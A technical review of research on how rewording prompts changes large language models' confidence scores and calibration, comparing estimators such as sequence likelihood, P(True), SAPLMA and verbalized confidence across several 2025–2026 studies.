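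Keeping the question fixed further restricts the test, because the model reads the same names and description of the fact every time. Mahaut and colleagues suspected that a model's record of a fact depends on the wording of the sentence that states it. Changing "Answer the question" to "Provide an answer" can't test that. The instructions are also similar to one another, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes are hard to write without altering the meaning.

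The ten estimators don't include sampled confidence, which changed most in the main test by Matta and colleagues. Xia and colleagues left it out because their measures already require many answers to each question, and sampling would multiply that number.

### Translating the robustness score

Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation of a question's scores across instructions. On SciQ, sequence likelihood had a robustness of 0.94, so its scores for a question typically deviated from their average by 0.06. SAPLMA, a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the answer, had a robustness of 0.89 (a deviation of 0.11), and verbalized confidence had a robustness of 0.99 (0.01).

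With ten scores, the gap between the highest and lowest is between 2 and √20 (about 4.5) times the standard deviation. Given these deviations, the average gap on SciQ was between about 0.12 and 0.27 for sequence likelihood, between 0.22 and 0.49 for SAPLMA, and no more than about 0.04 for verbalized confidence.

In the first version of the paper, a baseline that drew every score at random between 0 and 1 had a robustness of 0.73. SAPLMA's 0.89 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because its scores moved about 40% as much as random scores would.

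### Steady scores that ignore the answer

A useful score should also change when the answer changes. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and computed two more measures. Stability is one minus the standard deviation of the scores within the largest group, averaged over questions. Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| D_i^{\text{different}} - D_i^{\text{same}} \right|$$

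Here N is the number of questions. For each question, D^different is the average gap between a score in the largest group and one in the smallest, and D^same is the average gap between scores within the largest group.

In one example, GPT-4o was asked what the human oocyte leaves just before fertilization. Eight of its ten answers were versions of "Ovary", which is correct, and two were "Fallopian tube". P(True) was 1.00 for every version of "Ovary" and 0.00 for "Fallopian tube", so P(True) had a sensitivity of 1. GPT-4o stated a confidence of 0.90 for each "Ovary" answer, and 0.90 and 1.00 for the two wrong ones. The average gap in stated confidence between the "Ovary" and "Fallopian tube" answers was 0.05, and the gap among the "Ovary" answers was zero, so stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.05.

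Across SciQ, the sensitivity of verbalized confidence was only 0.03. Its robustness of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of quality, because confidence that hardly depends on the answer is unlikely to change much when the instruction is reworded. In an extreme case, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model stated a confidence of 0.95 for each of R&B, gospel, drama and reggae as the genre of the sitcom *Amen*.

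In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, the estimator that knows only the difficulty of each question had a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, despite its good calibration and its AUROC of 0.83. A short calculation explains the AUROC. Each simulated question has a chance c of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimator gives every answer to it a score of c. Correct answers come more often from easy questions, so their scores have density 2c. The share of wrong answers with a score below c is 2c − c². Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of c gives

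$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The estimator ranks answers well across questions because some questions are easier than others, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. They wouldn't help someone choose between "Ovary" and "Fallopian tube", for example.

P(IK) comes close to this in practice because it is computed from the question before the model answers. Its sensitivity was zero on every dataset, yet its AUROC on PopQA averaged 0.82 for the instruction-tuned models. Its robustness was still slightly below 1 because the instruction precedes the question and so affects the activation that the probe uses.

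### The trade-off across ten estimators

The next table averages the published results for instruction-tuned models over the four datasets. The deviation column is one minus the robustness score.

| Estimator | What it uses | Typical deviation | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted using the model's output distribution | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
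| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled with two fitted constants | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" in a second prompt | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Attention score | One statistic of how strongly tokens draw on each other | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Hidden score | One statistic of the activations in a single layer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA | Probe on the answer's last token | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
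| P(IK) | Probe on the question's last token | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized confidence | Number the model writes | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Calib1 | Separate text classifier | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

Of the ten confidence methods, scores from sequence likelihood, P(True) and SAPLMA changed most when the answer was different, and also when the instruction was reworded. Scores from the other seven hardly changed in either case. SAPLMA was the least steady of the ten and had the highest AUROC.

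Platt scaling shows that part of this trade-off comes from the scale of the scores. It fits two constants on questions with known answers and uses them to convert sequence likelihood into a better calibrated score. The conversion adds no information and keeps the ranking of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same, but it narrows the range of scores. When GPT-4o named the frog in the children's series *Hector's House*, sequence likelihood ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 over the ten instructions, while the rescaled score ranged only from 0.64 to 0.68.

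Robustness alone favors any method that confines its scores to a narrow band. Dividing sensitivity by deviation removes most of this effect, which makes the ratio a fairer basis for comparison. The ratio is roughly 3.5 to 4 for sequence likelihood, P(True) and Platt scaling, and below 2 for SAPLMA. It is unreliable for the steadiest scores because their deviations are only 0.01 or 0.02 after rounding.

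Calib1 is steady because, by the paper's description, it takes only the question and the answer as input, not the instruction. Its score cannot change when two instructions produce exactly the same answer, so any change should come from small differences in the answer, such as a full stop. The attention and hidden scores have the opposite strengths from SAPLMA. They are steady and well calibrated, with an average ECE of about 0.04, but they separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

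Sensitivity has a weakness too, because it counts any difference in confidence, whichever direction it goes. In the *Amen* example, P(True) was 0.03 for R&B and 0.75 for drama. Both answers are wrong, but the estimator's sensitivity on that question was 0.72. The formula takes absolute values, so chance differences can't cancel out, and even the random baseline scored 0.09, more than verbalized confidence did on SciQ. A good estimator needs high sensitivity, low deviation and a high AUROC.

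The results for reasoning models were similar. P(True) was slightly steadier, with a robustness of 0.95 to 0.97 across the datasets, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for the instruction-tuned models. On SciQ, SAPLMA was less steady for the reasoning models, at 0.84 compared with 0.91. Xia and colleagues suggest that short factual questions require little reasoning. They label only two models as reasoning models, both from Mistral, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and developer.

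### Two versions of the conclusion

The paper's conclusion changed between versions. In the abstract of the first version, from January 2026, Xia and colleagues warned that common methods often fail the new tests, and listed poor robustness to prompt changes among the failures. In the latest version, they report that most methods are robust.

For a typical question, the numbers support the later reading, even in the first version, where the five estimators had an average robustness between 0.90 and 0.99. P(True) had 0.94, about the same as in the latest results. Verbalized confidence changed more, from the least steady of the five to one of the steadiest, largely because the test changed. The researchers first tested it by rewording the request for confidence, but for the main results they now reword the request for an answer for all ten estimators.

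The earlier warning still applies to individual questions, because an average can hide rare but large swings. For the *Hector's House* question, P(True) was at least 0.99 under eight instructions but 0.68 and 0.38 under the other two. GPT-4o's answer, Kiki, was correct every time, but an application that withheld answers scoring below 0.8 would have withheld it under those two instructions.

The first abstract also included the criticism that many estimators don't respond to a changed answer. That criticism has held up much better. Seven of the ten estimators in the table have a sensitivity below 0.1.

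### Model size

Larger models were slightly steadier, but not consistently. The first version gives figures for each model, shown here as typical deviations. The rewording changed the answer instruction for the first two estimators and the confidence request for verbalized confidence.

| Model | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.080 |
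| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.092 | 0.155 | 0.075 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.179 | 0.071 | 0.085 |

P(True) became steadier with model size in the Qwen family, but in the OLMo family it was least steady in the largest model. Sequence likelihood became steadier only between the smallest and the middle model in each family. It was least steady in Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, the largest with a published size.

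Verbalized confidence is the exception. It improved at every step in both families. The smallest OLMo model had a robustness of 0.75, barely above the 0.73 for random numbers. Rewording only the answer instruction raised the same model's robustness to 0.96, so its stated confidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. Models this small may have trouble following an unfamiliar answer format, which larger models handle better.

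Platt scaling and Calib1 showed almost no trend with model size. Their deviations were about 0.01 to 0.02 for every model, so even the small models left little room for larger ones to improve.

### Rewording the request for confidence

The latest version repeats the comparison for verbalized confidence. Averaged over the four datasets, robustness was 0.986 when the answer instruction changed and 0.913 when the confidence request changed. The typical deviation was about six times as large when the confidence request changed (0.087 versus 0.014), and it was clearly larger on every dataset.

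The explanation Xia and colleagues suggest is that if a reworded answer instruction leads to the same answer, the model's input is nearly the same when it states its confidence. But rewording the confidence request changes the instruction the model follows when it writes the number.

Part of the increase comes from how the researchers converted the replies to scores. Five of the seven requests are for a number, and two are for a phrase from a list in which the highest option, "Almost Certain", counts as 0.95. A model that always gave the highest answer available would score 1.00 five times and 0.95 twice, a standard deviation of 0.023, which is about a quarter of the observed 0.087. The request for "certainty" is printed with a scale from 0 to 10, although the paper groups it with requests on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be a misprint, but if the models did receive that text, a reply of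 "1" could mean complete certainty or almost none.

The phrase lists also caused real disagreement. Scores agreed more closely when only the numerical scale or the key word changed than when the model had to choose a phrase, and models with up to 32 billion parameters struggled most with lettered options. For the *Hector's House* question, GPT-4o's seven scores were 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.95. If they are in the same order as the paper's list of requests, the 0.05 and 0.95 came from the same thirteen phrases, offered first as a plain list and then as lettered options. The standard deviation of the seven scores is 0.28, or 0.11 without the 0.05.

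Smaller changes to the request have smaller effects. Meyer and colleagues found an average change of 0.053 from paraphrasing the request for Claude Sonnet 5. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on exam questions and measured how well its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers, given its accuracy. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered the measure slightly. A scale from 0 to 20 did slightly better than one from 0 to 100 under every wording. This measure summarizes the whole dataset, so it could stay the same even if scores for individual questions changed.

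### High correlation with a uniform shift

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 questions about dated facts, such as who led an organization in 2016. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1. The other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The correlations between the two sets of scores were as follows.

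| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| With web search | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Kale takes this as evidence that the scores are reasonably stable. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90, so the differences between the four figures mean little.

A high correlation shows that the two prompts rank the answers similarly, but it doesn't show that the scores are equal. Pearson's correlation compares each score with the average of its own set, so it doesn't change if a new wording lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose five answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 under one prompt, and a second prompt lowers each by 0.15. The correlation is exactly 1, but three answers reach a threshold of 0.8 under the first prompt and only one does under the second. Kale does not report the average score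 for each prompt, so a shift like this could have gone unnoticed.

Individual scores can also differ noticeably when there is no overall shift. If both sets have the same average and the same standard deviation s, the typical difference between paired scores is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.86, this is about 0.11. Some of that could be variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which the check did not measure. The model also gave its answer and its confidence in the same reply, so a new wording could have changed the answer as well.

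The correlation between prompts reveals little about how high the confidence scores are. In Kale's results, web search made both models overconfident but hardly changed the correlations. ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A low correlation can also be misleading. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of asking a model for its confidence: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and decisions, and 0.247 between labels and decisions. But these formats differ in much more than wording, and 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats.

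The decisions to pass are better evidence of inconsistency. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.7, so the model should answer. Yet it passed on 26.8% of the questions where it had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Either the stated number was higher than the model's actual confidence, or the model did not apply the scoring rule properly.

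### The signal behind the stated number

Changing the request might alter how a model arrives at its confidence or only how it reports it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They compared the model's internal scores for the first tokens of high numbers (70 to 99) and low numbers (0 to 30) just before it wrote a number. They replaced the model's wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured how much its preference for high numbers changed. To find the parts responsible, they used cases in which this preference fell sharply.

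They repeated the search with three other confidence requests on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, using PopQA questions.

| Confidence request | Average change in the internal signal | Top ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
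| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components belong to the model rather than to one prompt. At least six of the ten components recurred each time, which partly supports this. But the size of the response varied threefold, so the request still matters a good deal. These numbers can't be converted into changes in stated confidence. The same substitution with the standard method also gave −8.50 in another of their tests, so the smaller differences between requests may have nothing to do with wording.

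That other test also helps explain why verbalized confidence is so insensitive to the answer. Replacing the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer lowered the signal by 7.71, almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer. The model seems biased toward whatever answer it gave, right or wrong.

Changing "your answer" to "the answer" can affect a model's confidence if it also changes whose answer the model is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked chat models how confident they were that an answer was correct, calling it "your answer" when it appeared in the model's own turn and "the answer" when the user supplied it. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, even though the questions and answers were the same.

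## Calibration error measured separately for each prompt

Developers who rely on confidence scores usually check their calibration under one prompt, which is of little use if calibration changes with the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 open-weight models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters under five prompts each. The calibration results come from five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7.6 billion parameters.

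The benchmarks were SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), AG News (the topic of a news item), ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. For each benchmark, every combination of model and prompt used the same 500 examples, and the models always output the most probable token.

| Prompt | Content | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Asks for only the letter of the correct option | None |
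| Reordered | Puts the instruction and the list of labels before the question | Rewording |
| Implicit | Gives the question, then "The answer is:" | Rewording, with the instruction removed |
| Examples | Adds three solved examples | New information |
| Changed format | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, with the letter on the last line | New format |

For the classification benchmarks, the changed format altered the output instruction and did not ask for reasoning. The paper calls its baseline prompt "surface_paraphrase", although the other prompts are the ones that depart from it.

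The paper and its supplement show how much each prompt's calibration error depends on the definition of token-probability confidence, but they do not list the errors themselves.

### Probability outside the answer letters

Karmakar and Chatterjee had each model produce a single token and recorded the probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens. The raw score is the probability of the chosen letter. The normalized score is that probability divided by the total probability of all the valid letters, as Jiang and colleagues did with candidate answers.

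Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.80 under one prompt and the other letters 0.10 in total. Under a second prompt, it tends to open with "The", so B gets 0.08 and the other letters 0.01. The raw score falls from 0.80 to 0.08, but the normalized score is 0.89 both times, because the model is less likely to start with a letter but still prefers B over the other options by the same ratio.

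The two definitions gave ECEs that differed by 0.149 on average over the 125 combinations, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of them. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B on SST-2 with the changed format, where ECE was 0.891 with raw scores and 0.066 with normalized ones. Normalizing can only raise a score, so the raw scores must have been far too low. The model was probably right about nine times in ten but gave its chosen label almost no probability as the first token.

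| Prompt | Mean difference in ECE | Median difference | Combinations above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.135 | 0.028 | 24% |
| Reordered | 0.085 | 0.056 | 4% |
| Implicit | 0.107 | 0.047 | 16% |
| Examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 52% |
| Changed format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 24% |

The difference between raw and normalized label probabilities depends on the prompt, so using raw probabilities can make a change in how replies begin look like a change in calibration. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that some models tend to begin replies with "The". *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that raw label probabilities mostly reflected how well a model had understood the task, and that normalizing them greatly improved the calibration curve.

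Normalizing does not guarantee good calibration, however. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, normalized the scores for "Yes" and "No" when models judged whether one variable directly causes another. The normalized scores were often close to 1 whether or not the judgment was correct. When a prompt asks for reasoning, the first token comes before the reasoning, so neither definition describes the model's final answer.

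### Stated confidence on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. The table shows each model's MMLU-Pro results, averaged over the two or three prompts for which at least 80% of its replies contained a readable number.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
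| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, and this gap accounts for almost all of the calibration error in stated confidence. Asking for a percentage instead changed the gap by less than 10 points for four of the models. For Llama, the gap fell from 60 points to 32, but only one prompt still gave enough readable replies.

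On the four easier benchmarks, usually either the two ECEs were nearly equal or stated confidence had the lower one. This is probably because small models state nearly the same number every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), about 92% of the readable numbers from seven models were 95% or higher. If a model always states 0.95, its ECE is the difference between 0.95 and its accuracy, which is 0.70 when it is right 25% of the time and 0.10 when it is right 85% of the time.

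A constant confidence score can therefore have a different ECE under each prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 0.188 between prompts, even excluding the step-by-step prompt. If the model had always stated the same confidence, higher than any of these accuracies, its ECE would also have varied by 0.188.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar ECEs for both kinds of score, with stated confidence often slightly better calibrated, so the large gap on MMLU-Pro does not hold generally.

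### Replies without a readable number

A model can also reply without a confidence number that a script can extract, which leaves nothing to check for calibration. The next table shows how often a script could extract a number from Mistral 7B's replies. The last column shows the results for the baseline prompt when it asks for a percentage.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Reordered | Examples | Implicit | Baseline, percentage |
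|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 32.4% |
| MNLI | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100% | 13.4% |
| AG News | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% | 10.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 20.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% | 77.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% | 64.2% |

Under the baseline prompt, only one of the 500 SST-2 replies was readable, as were three for AG News and 23 for MNLI. The first four columns use the same confidence request, so the difference must come from earlier in the conversation. The multiple-choice baseline tells the model to answer with only a letter, and Mistral may have kept following that instruction when asked for its confidence. Replies were also limited to eight tokens, which would cut off a number that came after an introduction.

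Most researchers drop unreadable replies. This can distort a calibration curve if readability is related to correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right, which is perfect calibration. If the confidence is readable for 72 of the 80 correct answers but only 10 of the 20 wrong ones, accuracy among the readable answers is 72/82, or 88%. The model now appears underconfident by 0.08. A second prompt that produced the same answers and confidences, all readable, would show no error, and the difference would look like an effect of wording.

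*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) replaces the missing numbers with zero, which creates a different error. In the example, this would give 18 answers a confidence of 0, although eight of them are correct, and raise ECE to 0.14. At most 5.9% of replies in that study were affected, so the effect was limited.

If readability depends only on the confidence the model would have stated, the rest of the calibration curve stays accurate. Expected calibration error (ECE) can still change, because it weights each part of the curve by the number of answers in it.

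Some evidence suggests that unreadable replies are not a random sample. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) disturbed models' internal activations and asked the models about the disturbance. Stronger disturbances produced more unreadable replies, so dropping those replies removed more trials from the disturbed group than from its control. The losses can also be large. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) discarded 17% of responses on average because a script could not extract the answer or the confidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the extraction script failed on 96% of Qwen3's truncated replies because the confidence field fell inside the model's reasoning.

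Researchers can check how much unreadable replies affect a result by trying the extreme cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) counted unreadable verdicts first as positive, then as negative, and then dropped them. The estimated error rate changed by at most 0.061. Researchers can also compare accuracy on the readable and unreadable replies, because they know whether each answer was correct even when its confidence is missing.

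The same reasoning supports the MMLU-Pro result. The readable confidence values averaged roughly 0.83 or more for every model. Even if the unreadable 20% were all zero, average confidence would still be about 0.66, more than twice the highest accuracy. But this reasoning can't produce a calibration curve for Mistral's baseline on SST-2 from a single number.

### Scoring rules and the DeepSeek model

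Measuring calibration also requires scoring the answers correctly. On ARC-Challenge, asking for step-by-step reasoning appeared to cut the five models' accuracy by 72% to 88%, because the scoring script looked for a letter at the start of the reply, then for one on a line of its own, and usually found neither. When Karmakar and Chatterjee had the models add a final letter to the same replies, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 0.104 to 0.896. The faulty scores would have given a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 an ECE of about 0.8.

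The scorer may also explain the results of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1. For each of ten models, Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the gap between the best and worst accuracy across the four prompts that did not change the format. The DeepSeek model had the largest gap on every benchmark, reaching 0.916 on SST-2.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the model's accuracy under its worst SST-2 prompt was at most 0.084, whereas guessing between the two labels would give about 0.5. A model that gets over 90% right under another wording is unlikely to choose the opposite sentiment almost every time. More likely, the script could not find a valid label.

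Reasoning models are especially prone to this. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) shows a prompt template for DeepSeek-R1 that puts a start-of-reasoning marker before everything the model writes. Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed only 32 tokens for an answer. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) allowed a similar 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 2,000 tokens on a simple word-comparison task, and 7% of its replies still contained no valid choice.

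This explanation is unconfirmed because Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored only the five main models, and only on the step-by-step prompt. They also describe the scoring rule in detail only for multiple-choice questions. Until someone rescores the DeepSeek replies, the 0.916 figure is poor evidence that training for reasoning makes a model sensitive to wording.

Model size did not predict the accuracy gap either, with rank correlations ranging from −0.244 on AG News to 0.474 on MNLI. With ten models, a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate trend. The gap also measures accuracy rather than confidence, and it includes the prompt with examples. Xia and colleagues' comparison of confidence estimators found mixed trends with model size.

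### Five paraphrased prompts for GPT-4o mini

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, reworded the prompt while keeping the task and reply format fixed. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions in nine subjects. They asked each question ten times under each of five prompts, then took the most common answer and the median confidence to reduce noise from repeated calls. The table gives the lowest and highest ECE across the five prompts.

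| Subject | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.122–0.139 | 0.136–0.151 |
| Computer science | 0.246–0.265 | 0.260–0.306 |
| Economics | 0.097–0.124 | 0.089–0.109 |
| Engineering | 0.467–0.492 | 0.303–0.342 |
| History | 0.279–0.352 | 0.314–0.454 |
| Law | 0.436–0.473 | 0.231–0.407 |
| Mathematics | 0.204–0.226 | 0.194–0.212 |
| Physics | 0.288–0.314 | 0.286–0.300 |
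| Psychology | 0.181–0.193 | 0.192–0.245 |

For stated confidence, ECE varied by less than 0.04 between prompts in every subject except history. It varied much more between subjects. The variation between prompts was also well below the average difference of 0.149 that Karmakar and Chatterjee found between the two definitions of token confidence, although they tested other models.

Zong and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is robust to paraphrasing because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. However, they report no intervals for ECE, and some of their Brier score intervals in economics, engineering, law and mathematics do not overlap. Those intervals appear too narrow. With 1,101 law questions and a 61% error rate, the error rate's margin should be about 0.029, but they report 0.009 to 0.013. Treating the ten calls per question as separate questions would produce margins of about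 that size. Correcting for this makes all the Brier intervals for stated confidence overlap.

Overlapping intervals are still weak evidence that calibration error doesn't differ between prompts. All five prompts used the same questions, so comparing the scores question by question would detect smaller effects than comparing the prompts' separate intervals.

Token probabilities were less consistent in history and law. In history, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities under one prompt (0.279 compared with 0.454) but a higher one under another (0.348 compared with 0.314). Some of this may be chance, since there were only 381 questions.

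The law figures for token probabilities are inconsistent. A Brier score is approximately the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus the variation in correctness among answers with similar confidence. At 39% accuracy, this variation cannot exceed 0.24, so the Brier score of 0.572 reported for one prompt implies an average squared gap of about 0.33, or at least 0.28 after allowing for the width of the confidence groups. ECE is the average gap, which must be at least as large as the average squared gap because no gap can exceed 1, but the reported ECE is 0.246.

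Under the prompt with the highest ECE, 0.407, the Brier score was better by about 0.1, so the two measures must have come from different scores or contain an error. Token confidence in law probably did change with wording, but the results conflict on whether calibration improved.

On 14,267 PopQA questions, four wordings of the prompt gave Brier scores of about 0.33 to 0.35 for both kinds of confidence score. Expected calibration error was close to 0.4, and 62% of the answers were wrong. Calibration was therefore similarly poor under all four wordings, though the confidence scores for individual questions can change even when these totals don't.

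### The same answer scored after different text

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* holds the answers fixed, so changes in accuracy cannot affect the comparison. Five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets and stated their confidence in the same reply. The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness unchanged, then changed the text before the answer and recomputed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

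| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The average ECE is almost identical for the two prompts, but the errors are mostly in opposite directions. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. ECE changed by 0.287 on average within a single combination, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out across combinations.

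The change in AUROC shows that the prompt affected more than the scale of the token probabilities. They ranked the answers better after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, outperformed token probabilities after the bare question but not after the original prompt, so a paper could report either result from the same answers.

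Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for only a short guess raised the mean score from 0.185 to 0.562 and AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply in both cases. This is plausibly because a chat model given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so a bare "Canberra" gets a low probability even if the model's confidence in that answer is high. Like the difference between raw and normalized scores, this change reflects the expected form of the reply as well as its content.

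The bare question and the original prompt are not paraphrases, because only the original prompt specifies the form of the answer. The short-guess instruction and the original prompt are more comparable, since both request a brief guess. Between those two, ECE changed by 0.113 and AUROC by 0.050 on average, and the better kind of score did not clearly switch in any combination.

ECE was no more stable in larger models. Its average change was between 0.337 and 0.359 for Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. ECE changed less for base models, by 0.140, but three of the five often did not follow the requested format, so the researchers had to discard most of those models' replies.

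The effect was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options and both prompts requested a letter. ECE then changed by 0.071 on average, or by 0.027 when Qwen3.5-9B is excluded.

### Reusing a calibration curve under another prompt

Developers often correct miscalibrated scores with a calibration map, a curve fitted to answers whose correctness they know. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* also tests whether a map fitted under one prompt works under another. The researchers fitted each map with isotonic regression, which produces a curve that never decreases as the raw score rises, and tested it on answers not used in the fitting.

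| Scores tested after | Brier score, map from the same text | Brier score, map from the other text |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.196 | 0.320 |
| Original prompt | 0.170 | 0.319 |

The second column is the first plus the reported average penalties. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so the transferred maps did worse than that constant. Platt scaling did as badly when its map came from the original prompt. When the map was transferred to the original prompt instead, the Brier score rose less, from 0.170 to about 0.219.

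Calibration was therefore most stable when the rewording left the task, the reply format and the method of computing the score unchanged, as with stated confidence in most of the subjects Zong and colleagues tested, though that evidence comes from one older model. Calibration was much less reliable when the new prompt changed how a reply was likely to begin, whether it contained a readable number, or how often the model was right. A paraphrase can have any of these effects without changing the question, so a developer who rewords a prompt needs to recheck the calibration map and any confidence threshold under the new wording.

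## Synonym swaps, reworded answers and reordered options

Rewording an answer affects token-probability confidence most directly, because one meaning can correspond to many strings of tokens, each with its own probability.

### One answer, several strings

Suppose a model is asked which country first landed people on the Moon. It gives "USA" a probability of 0.35, "the United States" 0.30 and "the Soviet Union" 0.35 (invented numbers). The right country has a total probability of 0.65, but neither of the correct strings is more probable than the wrong one.

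Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "the United States", 0.35 to "USA" and 0.35 to "the Soviet Union". A multiple-choice test that offers "the United States" and "the Soviet Union", and normalizes over those two options, gives the right answer a confidence of 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. Replacing "the United States" with "USA" raises it to 0.50. Only adding the probabilities of the two correct strings gives the model's total confidence in the right answer, 0.65. Sampling largely avoids the problem if the researcher groups answers by meaning, since about 65% of the samples would fall into the correct group.

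Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave the problem its name. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines its size as the probability that the listed options lose to their synonyms:

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \left( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right)$$

Here x is the question, ℓ is a listed option and G_ℓ is the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, including ℓ itself. In the Moon example with "the United States" listed, the competition is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35.

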